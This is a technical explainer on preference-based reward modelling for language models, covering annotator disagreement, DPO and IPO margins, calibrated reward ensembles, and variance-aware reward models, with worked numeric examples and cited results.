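Without the penalty, minimizing log loss matches each response's total predicted wins to its total actual wins, as noted earlier. Raising a response's score raises its predicted chance against every opponent, so a response with a higher score must have a higher total. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

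Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to C. The best-fitting scores therefore put B above A:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

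A 60% majority prefers A to B, but the model predicts the reverse. Average utility might also favour A, if the 60% like it very much and the other differences in utility are small. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60% falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

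Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Those students benefit greatly from the information, while most users find it slightly annoying. Suppose 80% of users always prefer other content and 20% always want the information. The fitted margin for including it is then ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, however much the grant is worth to the students who need it.

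When people choose without noise, Borda count amounts to replacing each person's utility for a response with the response's rank in that person's own ordering, then averaging. This reduces the influence of extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is harmful in the Pell Grant case but could guard against a small group with extreme views.

If people's deviations from the average utility are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each, the fitted scores still rank the responses by average utility under mild conditions. The deviations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 probably aren't independent, because someone who likes detail will tend to value every long response more than the average person does.

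Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a spread, divides the difference between two averages by their combined spread and applies the normal curve. This is Thurstone's full law with independent impressions. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower share for the combined data correctly indicated a hidden cause of disagreement.

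The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, a pessimistic estimate, reduced this to 20% with the version that predicts an average and a spread, and to 13% with another version. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

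When Zhang and colleagues tried the average-and-spread version on their own data, it was only slightly better than chance at finding contested pairs, with an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy was 53% and 57%, compared with 65–68% for ordinary reward models. Their more successful version also used ties and the strength of each preference, which suggests that the choice between two responses alone contains too little information to learn the spread well.

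### Why comparisons cannot reveal the average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single language model for everybody should maximize the average of people's rewards, because each person's scores have an arbitrary zero. A rule that chooses the response whose least satisfied user has the highest reward compares one person's reward with another's. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores could therefore change the choice without changing any prediction about what that person prefers. The same addition raises the average of every response equally, so it doesn't change which response has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards gives a consistent order, and equal weights are the natural choice.

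The average still depends on a questionable unit. A person's margin measures how consistently they choose, so a margin of −6 means they would pick A about once in 400 tries. Someone might choose just as consistently between two fonts without caring much about either. Treating margins as strengths of preference assumes that people are more consistent when more is at stake for them.

Even with this assumption, anonymous comparisons can't determine the average margin. In the table of populations above, the last two rows have the same share choosing A but average margins of opposite sign. No method can rank A and B correctly for both populations, because even unlimited labels from the two would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version of this for people who choose without noise.

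Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice curve and to methods that only need to beat chance. If everyone in a population has a margin of 1, 73% choose A. If instead 10% have a margin of 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average is still 1, but only 55% choose A. If 1% have a margin of 100, the share is 50.5%. Concentrating the same average in fewer and fewer people brings the labels as close to coin flips as desired, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every population with that average.

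In their summarization example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but people choose medium summaries over either alternative in 50.3% of comparisons, and that slim majority gives medium summaries the highest fitted score.

The researchers found a similar reversal when they modelled a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although none of the three political groups ranked it first, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". The rewards came from a model of how people answer surveys, so this example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it affects chatbots.

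### What it takes to learn more

Asking each person the same question twice can reveal a divided population. Shirali and colleagues use such repeated answers to estimate how much margins vary between people, then add a correction to DPO. The correction is approximate and works best when people don't differ too much. For the population with margins of +2 and −6, the underlying formula predicts that 97% choose A, but the true share is 53%.

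They also give an exact method for Bradley-Terry annotators, but it requires a label from every type of person on every pair. Suppose there are two equally common types, with margins of +2 and −6. The chance that both choose A, divided by the chance that both choose B, is exp(2) × exp(−6), or exp(−4). When both types agree, the log-odds of A are therefore −4, and dividing by the number of types gives the average margin of −2.

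The drawback is that the method discards every pair of labels that disagree, which is 88% of the pairs in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three annotator types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard these pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this but requires more resources.

One test used Anthropic's prompts and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, medium or short text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the same change raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. Ignoring the differences between users therefore lowered agreement only modestly in this simulation, although the theory allows for much worse.

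### Matching the shares with several reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward functions, each with a weight, rather than trying to recover the average reward or any annotator's preferences. The predicted share of annotators who prefer response A to response B is the total weight of the functions that score A higher.

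They call such an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share of annotators who prefer A is at most ε. This is stricter than the usual definition of calibration, which allows errors on different pairs to cancel. The model in the earlier example, which outputs 0.7 for pairs with true shares of 0.6 and 0.8, has a pairwise error of 0.01.

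An ensemble can match shares that no single set of scores can. In the mixture example, the true shares were 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C. Four reward functions reproduce them if they have these rankings and weights:

| Ranking | Weight |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.71 |
| A, C, B | 0.02 |
| B, A, C | 0.02 |
| C, B, A | 0.25 |

But half of the people in that example were indifferent, and nobody consistently ranked C first, so the ensemble matches the vote shares without representing individual voters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues accept this because many different populations can produce the same shares.

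They prove that an ensemble doesn't need to be large. Suppose you could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators. For a pair with true share p, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Some ensemble of 25 functions therefore has a mean squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical miss of at most 10 percentage points. But even with a single prompt and known shares, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

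Another theorem limits the weight of outliers in the ensemble. For a chosen factor β of at least 2, a reward function is an outlier if it disagrees with annotators more than β times as often as the best function does, plus an allowance for the ensemble's own error. Outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight, and removing them adds a limited amount of error.

This guarantee is weak where people are divided. In the MultiPref data that Halpern and colleagues used, 63% of annotators sided with the majority on average, so every reward function disagrees with at least 37% of the choices. If β is above 2.7, an outlier would have to disagree more than 100% of the time. At 2.7, the theorem allows outliers to have 59% of the weight.

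Given enough pairs, the ensemble that best fits the observed shares comes close to the best fit for the true shares, even with only a few annotators per pair. Its measured error is still higher than its true error, because a few votes give only a rough estimate of the true share. If that share is 0.7 and four people vote, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of about 0.05.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues built each ensemble by adding one reward function at a time. They trained each new function on the difference between the observed shares and the current ensemble's predictions, then adjusted all the weights. They built ensembles of eight functions for four datasets, starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the datasets have human labels: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries. The fourth, PersonalLLM, uses ten existing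 reward models as its annotators. The functions in each ensemble ranked new responses differently, though the rankings were more alike for the small Reddit dataset.

On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower squared error than any single reward function that always picks one response. Improvement tapered off at around six functions. However, the single function is a weak baseline. At best, it predicts a share of 1 for the majority's choice, so its error is (1 − p)² on a pair where a share p of annotators sides with the majority. Predicting 0.5 has an error of (p − 0.5)². The second error minus the first is p − 0.75, so predicting 0.5 for every pair beats the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%.

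The average majority was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2, 76% in PersonalLLM and 84% in the Reddit summaries. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two reward functions with opposite rankings and equal weights should beat the single function without learning anything about people's preferences. The results for PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries are harder to explain this way.

The comparison also leaves out the sigmoid. A single Bradley-Terry model can predict any share between 0 and 1, and Halpern and colleagues note that training it on the observed shares is consistent with its own assumptions. However, its log-odds for preferring A to C must equal the sum of its log-odds for A over B and B over C. Training such a model on the same shares and comparing its squared error with the ensemble's would show how much this constraint increases error on real data.

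## One label per pair in DPO and IPO

Halpern and colleagues fitted their ensembles to the share of annotators who preferred each response. Most preference datasets don't include these shares, because either one person labels each pair or the developers merge several votes into a single label. The observed frequency is then 0 or 1 for every pair, whatever the true probability.

Sun and Shen contrast reward-training data with Chatbot Arena, where people compare whole language models. Chatbot Arena has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Reward training typically uses half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears only once. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N ln N comparisons. For 20,000 responses, that is about 198,000, but the typical dataset has 10,000.

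If a pair's only label favours A, the log loss is ln(1 + exp(−d)). This is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and it never stops falling. Suppose the margin starts at zero, can vary freely and follows gradient descent in small steps. Its size then depends on the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size:

| Training time | Margin | Sigmoid of the margin |
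|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 |

Training ten times as long adds about ln 10, or 2.3, to the margin. If people prefer A 80% of the time, the correct margin is 1.39. Training passes that value at time 4.4, and nothing in the data shows that it should stop there.

### What keeps the margins finite

The classical condition for finite scores is that no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest. This condition fails when each response appears only once, and reward models rely on shared parameters instead. Suppose a model's only parameter is a bonus for citing a source. In each of 100 pairs, one response cites a source and the other doesn't, and 80 of the 100 labels favour the one that does. Minimising log loss sets the bonus to ln 4, or about 1.39, so the model predicts a probability of 0.8 that the response citing a source is preferred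 in each pair. The model learns this probability by pooling similar pairs, even though each pair has only one label.

A network that can also tell the 100 pairs apart could memorize the 20 exceptions. Once it ranks every training pair in the order its label gives, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite scores minimize it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for losses that use graded preferences such as "slightly better".

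They trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model for eight passes through HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. In the 433 comparisons it got wrong, the worse response's reward was higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. A margin of 3.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 98% that people prefer the worse response. Bai and colleagues made a single pass through their human comparisons and found good calibration on held-out pairs. The two teams used different models and data, so the number of passes may not be the only reason for the difference.

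Developers can also add a penalty on large margins, but the penalty determines the probability for any pair that the network can fit separately. With a penalty of 0.1 × d², the best margin for a single label is 1.18, and the sigmoid gives 0.76. With 0.01 × d², the best margin is 2.82, and the sigmoid gives 0.94.

More data helps if the true rewards vary smoothly with the features that the network uses. Under that and other conditions, Sun and Shen prove that the fitted reward differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, even with one label per pair. Their error bound is weaker for lopsided pairs, where a small error in the probability produces a large error in the margin. Underestimating the probability by half a percentage point lowers the margin by 0.02 when the true probability is 0.5 and by 0.41 when it is 0.99.

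### Unanimous labels and DPO's penalty

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that unbounded margins are especially harmful in DPO. The DPO margin is τ × h, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty and h is the change in the log-odds of the two responses relative to the reference model.

Log loss makes the margin equal the log-odds of the preference, so the best h is ln(p/(1 − p))/τ. For p = 0.8 and τ = 1, the policy multiplies the odds of A against B by 4. Strengthening the penalty to τ = 10 reduces this factor to 1.15, as intended. If p = 1, the log-odds are infinite, so h is infinite for any τ and the policy never produces B.

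Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that the reference model produces equally often. The table extends their example to p = 0.8 and adds their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO):

| Penalty τ | DPO, p = 0.8 | DPO, p = 1 | IPO, p = 0.8 | IPO, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

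Each entry is the probability that the best policy gives to A. Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. Even with three labels per pair, a response that people prefer 80% of the time wins all three labels 51% of the time.

Ordinary reward training is less affected by having only one label per pair. Azar and colleagues attribute this to reward models underfitting such labels. The optimal rewards are infinite, but regularization keeps the fitted ones finite, and the policy then trains on those moderate rewards. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop its training early.

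They also trained small policies on three responses, with one label for each pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO converged to always choosing A at every penalty strength they tried. IPO stayed closer to the reference when the penalty was strong.

A second experiment has three responses, one of which never wins. Azar and colleagues consider this case more common in real data, because many responses appear only once or twice. They report that DPO drove the losing response's probability to zero however strong the penalty was. But the two comparisons they list involve only the other two responses, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss depends on the third response's score. The description probably omits a comparison. The claim still holds for a response that loses its only comparison, because log loss keeps lowering its score.

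### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues describe both methods as maximizing the average of some function of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the function for DPO is the log-odds. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising one from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. DPO therefore rewards the second improvement much more, though it affects fewer than one choice in 100. IPO uses the probability itself, so the two improvements are worth 0.1 and 0.009.

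In practice, IPO replaces log loss with a squared loss. For each label, it minimizes

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the change in log-odds in favour of the recorded winner. The loss is lowest at a finite value and rises again if h grows further. A stronger penalty moves that value closer to zero.

Suppose a share p of the labels on one pair favour A. The expected loss is p(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)(h + 1/(2τ))², which is smallest at h = (p − ½)/τ. The margin τ × h is therefore p − ½, and adding ½ to it recovers the probability p. For example, the margin is 0.3 when p = 0.8 and 0.49 when p = 0.99.

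This works for a pair with many labels, or for a model that pools similar pairs. In the example with the sources, IPO would set the margin to 0.3, from which one can recover 0.8. But a network flexible enough to fit every label separately gives every recorded winner a margin of ½. The policy stays regularized, but the margins no longer distinguish a preference of 80% from one of 99%.

With three or more responses, adding ½ to IPO's margin can give the wrong probability even with unlimited labels, because IPO's squared loss still fits one score per response, and such scores can't match every set of probabilities. IPO's margin is the difference between the two responses' average win rates against the responses in the dataset. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.80, and A to C with probability 0.85. If the dataset samples all pairs equally, the margins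 are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.43, so adding ½ gives 0.72, 0.72 and 0.93 instead of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument that the squared loss keeps the policy near the reference and that DPO's loss does not. Azar and colleagues tested only small examples and left language models to later work. In an early test, however, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained language models on general reasoning and mathematics, then on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Both DPO and IPO made the models significantly worse at the earlier tasks, while the paper's own method preserved their performance. A finite target for the training pairs doesn't guarantee that a policy keeps its other abilities, which those pairs may not test.

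### What log loss does with better labels

The argument against log loss depends on the labels, because the best margin is finite when a pair has many labels and they disagree. Storing the share of labels that favor one response as a single soft label gives the same result, because its loss is the same weighted average of the losses for the two outcomes. Azar and colleagues' own proof that DPO and reward training lead to the same policy assumes that finite best rewards exist.

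If everybody prefers A, an infinite margin is also calibrated. The objection is then about how far the policy should move, which is a separate decision from estimating the probability. A developer could estimate probabilities with log loss and use them to compute each response's average win rate as the reward. Azar and colleagues note that reinforcement learning with this reward would also optimize IPO's objective, although it takes more compute than training on the comparisons directly.

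Soft labels help calibration only if they come from measured shares of people who prefer each response. Label smoothing also makes the best margin finite, but the developer chooses the smoothing rate. Afsharrad and colleagues describe another scheme that assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four strengths of preference, which correspond to margins from 2.94 down to 0.62. These probabilities are calibrated only if 95% of people agree about the pairs that one annotator called significantly different, and the assigned percentages also hold at the other levels.

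### Converting margins from other losses

The sigmoid is the right conversion only for a model trained with ordinary log loss. Other losses reach their minimum at different margins, even with unlimited labels on the same pair:

| Loss | Best margin, p = 0.8 | Best margin, p = 0.99 | Conversion to a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss with the sigmoid | 1.39 | 4.60 | Sigmoid of d |
| Log loss with the normal curve | 0.84 | 2.33 | Cumulative normal curve at d |
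| Exponential loss | 0.69 | 2.30 | Sigmoid of 2d |
| Squared loss towards +1 or −1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | (1 + d)/2 |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 | None |

The argument for the normal curve is the same as for the sigmoid. Minimizing log loss makes the prediction equal p, and the margin is then the value at which the curve equals p.

Exponential loss is exp(−d) if the label favours A and exp(d) if it favours B. The expected loss is p·exp(−d) + (1 − p)·exp(d), which is lowest when exp(2d) = p/(1 − p), so the best margin is half the log-odds. Applying the plain sigmoid to that margin would give 67% for a preference of 80%, and 91% for one of 99%.

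The squared loss has a target of +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins, so the margin that minimizes it is the average label, 2p − 1. IPO uses the same loss with targets of +½ and −½. With the ±1 targets, a margin m converts to a probability of (1 + m)/2, but a network can output a margin of 1.3 for a new pair, which would mean a probability of 115%. Capping such values at 100% gives a valid probability but not necessarily a calibrated one.

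Hinge loss is zero once the recorded winner leads by at least 1, and otherwise equals 1 minus its lead. If A leads B by d and a fraction p of labels favour A, the expected loss for d between −1 and 1 is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 + d), which has slope 1 − 2p. When most labels favour A, this slope is negative, so minimizing the loss raises the margin to 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. Beyond 1, only the labels favouring B add to the loss, so minimizing it brings the margin back to 1. The fitted margin therefore shows which response the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is.

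When a pair has only one label, the first three losses keep decreasing as the margin grows without bound, while the last two reach their minimum at a margin of 1. The hinge loss also stays at its minimum for any larger margin. A finite margin therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a probability. The conversions in the table also assume that the margin can reach its best value for each pair, but it may not if there are too few labels or the preferences are inconsistent.

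### Adding the strength of preference

Some datasets record how much better the winner was, and developers have changed the log loss to use this information. For the Llama 2 models, Meta subtracted a margin term m from the winner's lead d, giving the loss −ln sigmoid(d − m). According to Afsharrad and colleagues, Meta tried m = 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

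The simplest case is a fixed m that always counts against A, whoever wins. Log loss then makes d − m equal the log-odds, so

d = m + ln(p/(1 − p))

For p = 0.8 and m = 3, the margin is 4.39 and the plain sigmoid gives 98.8%, although people choose A only 80% of the time. Llama 2 subtracts the term from the margin of whichever response the annotator chose, so labels favoring B lower the best margin slightly, to 4.10, and the sigmoid gives 98.4%.

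One could correct for m if it were the same for every pair, but it depends on an annotator's rating, which a new pair doesn't have yet. The formula also doesn't give the two possible labels probabilities that sum to 1. With d = 0 and m = 1, it gives each response a 27% chance, leaving 46% unassigned. Rao and Kupper's model of ties would assign that 46% to a tie, but the usual training data has no tie label.

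Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) state in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that their version of the margin loss is a surrogate and not the probability of a recorded label. Their best policy beat ordinary DPO in 65–68% of comparisons on HelpSteer3, according to a reward model. That policy also used a learned scale for each prompt and corrected for response length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the margin term.

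*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares the margin loss with a "scaled" loss, which multiplies the ordinary log loss by the strength of preference, so that a strong preference counts like several weak ones. If every label on a pair has the same strength, the margin that minimizes the loss doesn't change. But suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer A, with a weight of 1, and 20% strongly prefer B, with a weight of 3. The weighted share for A is 0.8/1.4, or 57%, and the margin is 0.29 instead of the 1.39 it would be without weights. A developer might want strong preferences to count for more, but the sigmoid of the margin no longer predicts the share of annotators who prefer A.

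Three to five annotators had compared most pairs, so the researchers could have trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response. Instead, they averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and rounded the result. They discarded the 10% of tasks with the widest spread among those ratings and the 22% of samples that averaged to zero. This left 7,118 pairs with one label each. A model calibrated to these labels would be overconfident about individual annotators' preferences, because merging the ratings removed much of the disagreement.

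The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and measured accuracy on RewardBench. They repeated the comparison with models that had first learned to predict helpfulness ratings:

| Loss | Trained from scratch | After training on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin term | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled loss | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did best in both columns. When Wang and colleagues used the same three losses for DPO, the resulting policies differed by no more than the margin of error on two chatbot benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. They also call Bradley-Terry scores "not calibrated", but they mean that the scores have no fixed range. Their best model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 over many prompts. That range doesn't show whether the margins between responses to the same prompt predict people's choices.

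Later comparisons did not produce a consistent winner. Afsharrad and colleagues tested the margin term, the scaled loss and soft labels against their own ordinal method on three smaller language models. The average RewardBench scores were:

| Language model and training data | Margin term | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Ordinal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
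| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

The ordinal method came first in three of the six settings, the scaled loss in two and soft labels in one. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the ordinal method came first in four of six.

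The ordinal method, unlike the margin term, gives every rating a proper probability. It learns thresholds that divide the possible margins into ranges, one for each rating. Suppose the thresholds on either side of a tie are −0.5 and 0.5. At a margin of 1, the probability that the annotator prefers A at any strength is the sigmoid of 1 − 0.5, or 62%. The probability of preferring B is the sigmoid of −1.5, or 18%, and a tie has the remaining 20%. Converting a margin to these probabilities therefore requires the thresholds as well as the sigmoid.

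Afsharrad and colleagues say their method also gives much better calibrated models. It made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary log loss, and the average lead of the wrong response fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in errors is a real improvement, but the smaller leads are harder to interpret because the method penalizes large thresholds, which can shrink every margin, including those on pairs the model gets right. Showing better calibration would require comparing predicted and observed frequencies.

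### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

A fitted margin can depend on which other responses are in the dataset, even with unlimited labels and the right conversion. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every case where the fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the wrong probability for some pair.

They assume that both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution, such as the outputs of one language model. The win rates predicted by the fitted scores then match each response's average win rate against that distribution, as with the totals of wins described earlier. Suppose the scores overestimate how often A beats C and underestimate how often A beats B, so that A's average is still correct. If C becomes more common in the data, the overestimate gets more weight and A's predicted average becomes too high. The scores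 then have to change to match the average again, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The familiar three responses show how large the effect can be. The first row below gives the true probabilities, and the others give the log-loss fits for different mixtures of responses:

| Shares of A, B and C in the data | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
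| Equal shares | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The fit is best for the pairs that appear most often in the dataset. Between the last two rows, the margin of A over C rises from 1.88 to 2.64. This dependence on the mix of pairs matters whenever training changes the policy, because the policy's new responses form a new mixture. Munos and colleagues conclude that the reward model would have to be relearned each time.

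IPO has this dependence too, because its objective is the average win rate against a particular set of responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses IPO's solution as a function of the sampling strategy and analyzes DPO similarly.

The theorem also raises a question about an example from Azar and colleagues, in which one of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. IPO chose that response, but DPO chose one that wins 99% of its comparisons with one rival and only 25% with each of the other two. If the data had contained all pairs equally often, the scores that minimize log loss would have ranked the first response highest, because it has the highest average win rate. DPO's choice must therefore have another cause, such as uneven sampling or incomplete training.

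Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes both responses as input and outputs a preference probability. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent any set of pairwise probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its predictions are correct for every pair in the data, however often each pair appears. In practice, it will be less accurate on rare pairs. It also doesn't solve the problem of having only one label per pair, because a network that memorizes the labels will again predict 0 or 1.

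They use this model to search for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any competing policy. In a summarization test judged by another language model, the best version of their method won about 60% of comparisons against ordinary reward training. They caution that the two approaches used different learned models, so the comparison doesn't establish which approach is better.

### When the right order is enough

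Sun and Shen argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, a goal they call order consistency. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger, but they don't specify a curve.

This allows a simpler method. A classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, and the log-odds of that prediction become the reward score. Suppose the data has only A and B, and A wins 80% of the time. The classifier gives A log-odds of 1.39 and B log-odds of −1.39. The margin is 2.77, and its sigmoid is 94%. This ranks A and B correctly but overstates the 80% probability that A wins. Halving the margin would correct it here, but the correction would be different if the data included other opponents.

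Sun and Shen also prove that a model that agrees with the labels often enough will usually match the true order. Their guarantee requires agreement on more than 85% of comparisons. Anthropic's largest reward model reached about 72% on its helpfulness data, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it, although its ranking might still be good.

Order consistency isn't enough for a policy trained on average reward. Munos and colleagues give an example where the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, with reward scores of 0 for A, ln 9 for B and ln 2 for C. A policy can either always produce C, or produce A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time. The mixture has the higher average reward, 0.73 against 0.69, but people prefer C to a response from the mixture 50.5% of the time.

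Replacing each score with its sigmoid keeps the order of the three responses but reverses the choice between the policies. The scores become 0.50, 0.90 and 0.67, and the mixture's average falls to 0.63, below C's 0.67.

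## A reward model that learns its own noise level

The sizes of reward scores affect a policy trained on average reward, and they depend on the assumed amount of noise in people's choices. If 80% of people choose A over B, the margin that predicts this under the ordinary sigmoid is 1.39. At a temperature of 2, the margin is 2.77 and the prediction is still 80%, because the formula uses only the margin divided by the temperature. Ordinary reward training sets the temperature to 1 rather than estimating it.

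Some reward models estimate the noise instead. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train one that outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the predicted probability is

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Siththaranjan and colleagues used this form of Thurstone's law. An ordinary reward model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin, but theirs can also assign a large standard deviation to a controversial response.

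### Why comparisons cannot fix the noise level

Fang and colleagues begin with a proposition that the comparisons do not uniquely determine the means and standard deviations. Adding the same number to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number.

If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the difference is 1 and the combined spread is √2, or 1.414. Their ratio is 0.707, and the normal curve gives a probability of 0.76. Doubling the means and standard deviations doubles the difference to 2 and the combined spread to 2.828, so the probability stays the same. The same holds for any positive multiplier, because it cancels in the ratio.

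With the sigmoid too, if the noise level is fixed in advance and enough pairs are compared, the choice probabilities determine the scores up to an added constant, as with chess ratings. If the noise level is unknown, they determine the scores only up to an added constant and a multiplier.

Chatbot comparisons constrain the means and standard deviations even less than the proposition states. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant and its own multiplier. A prompt with only two responses also provides just one share of votes from which to estimate two means and two standard deviations. If the means are equal, the prediction is 50% whatever the standard deviations are. The model can therefore learn the standard deviations only by generalizing from other prompts.

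### Two anchor questions

To remove the ambiguity, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses. One records whether the response is above a low quality threshold, and the other whether it is above a high one. Together, the labels sort responses into bad, normal and good.

Let the low threshold be 0 and the high one 1. Suppose 84% of people place a response above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one. On the normal curve, the low threshold is then one standard deviation below the mean and the high threshold is exactly at the mean. The mean is therefore 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If only 69% place the response above the low threshold, that threshold is half a standard deviation below the mean, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. In general, if z₁ and z₂ are the points at which the normal curve equals the two shares,

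s = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = low threshold + s × z₁

The values 0 and 1 are still arbitrary, but if everyone means the same thing by "normal" and "good", the two thresholds can serve as the fixed points that Elo's scale lacked. Differences in people's standards inflate the estimated standard deviations.

Existing preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them. They scored every response with either the existing reward model Skywork or one of two DeepSeek V4 language models, then put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. A single machine score per response can supply a unit, but it can't show how much people disagree about the response.

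The method recovered both the means and the standard deviations in a simulation where the anchor labels and the comparisons came from the same known utilities. For the main test, the researchers trained on four datasets, using the share of annotators who preferred each response and dropping pairs with an even split. The table shows results for two of the datasets and an 8-billion-parameter language model. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

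| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench accuracy | MultiPref: PPE-P log loss | HelpSteer2: RewardBench accuracy | HelpSteer2: PPE-P log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 72.6% | 0.663 | 87.1% | 0.732 |
| Bradley-Terry, majority votes | 69.0% | 0.911 | 85.1% | 0.669 |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 78.3% | 0.660 | 88.2% | 0.754 |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.9% | 0.652 | 88.0% | 0.659 |
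| Anchors from DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 0.658 | 88.8% | 0.676 |
| Anchors from DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.1% | 0.654 | 87.6% | 0.651 |

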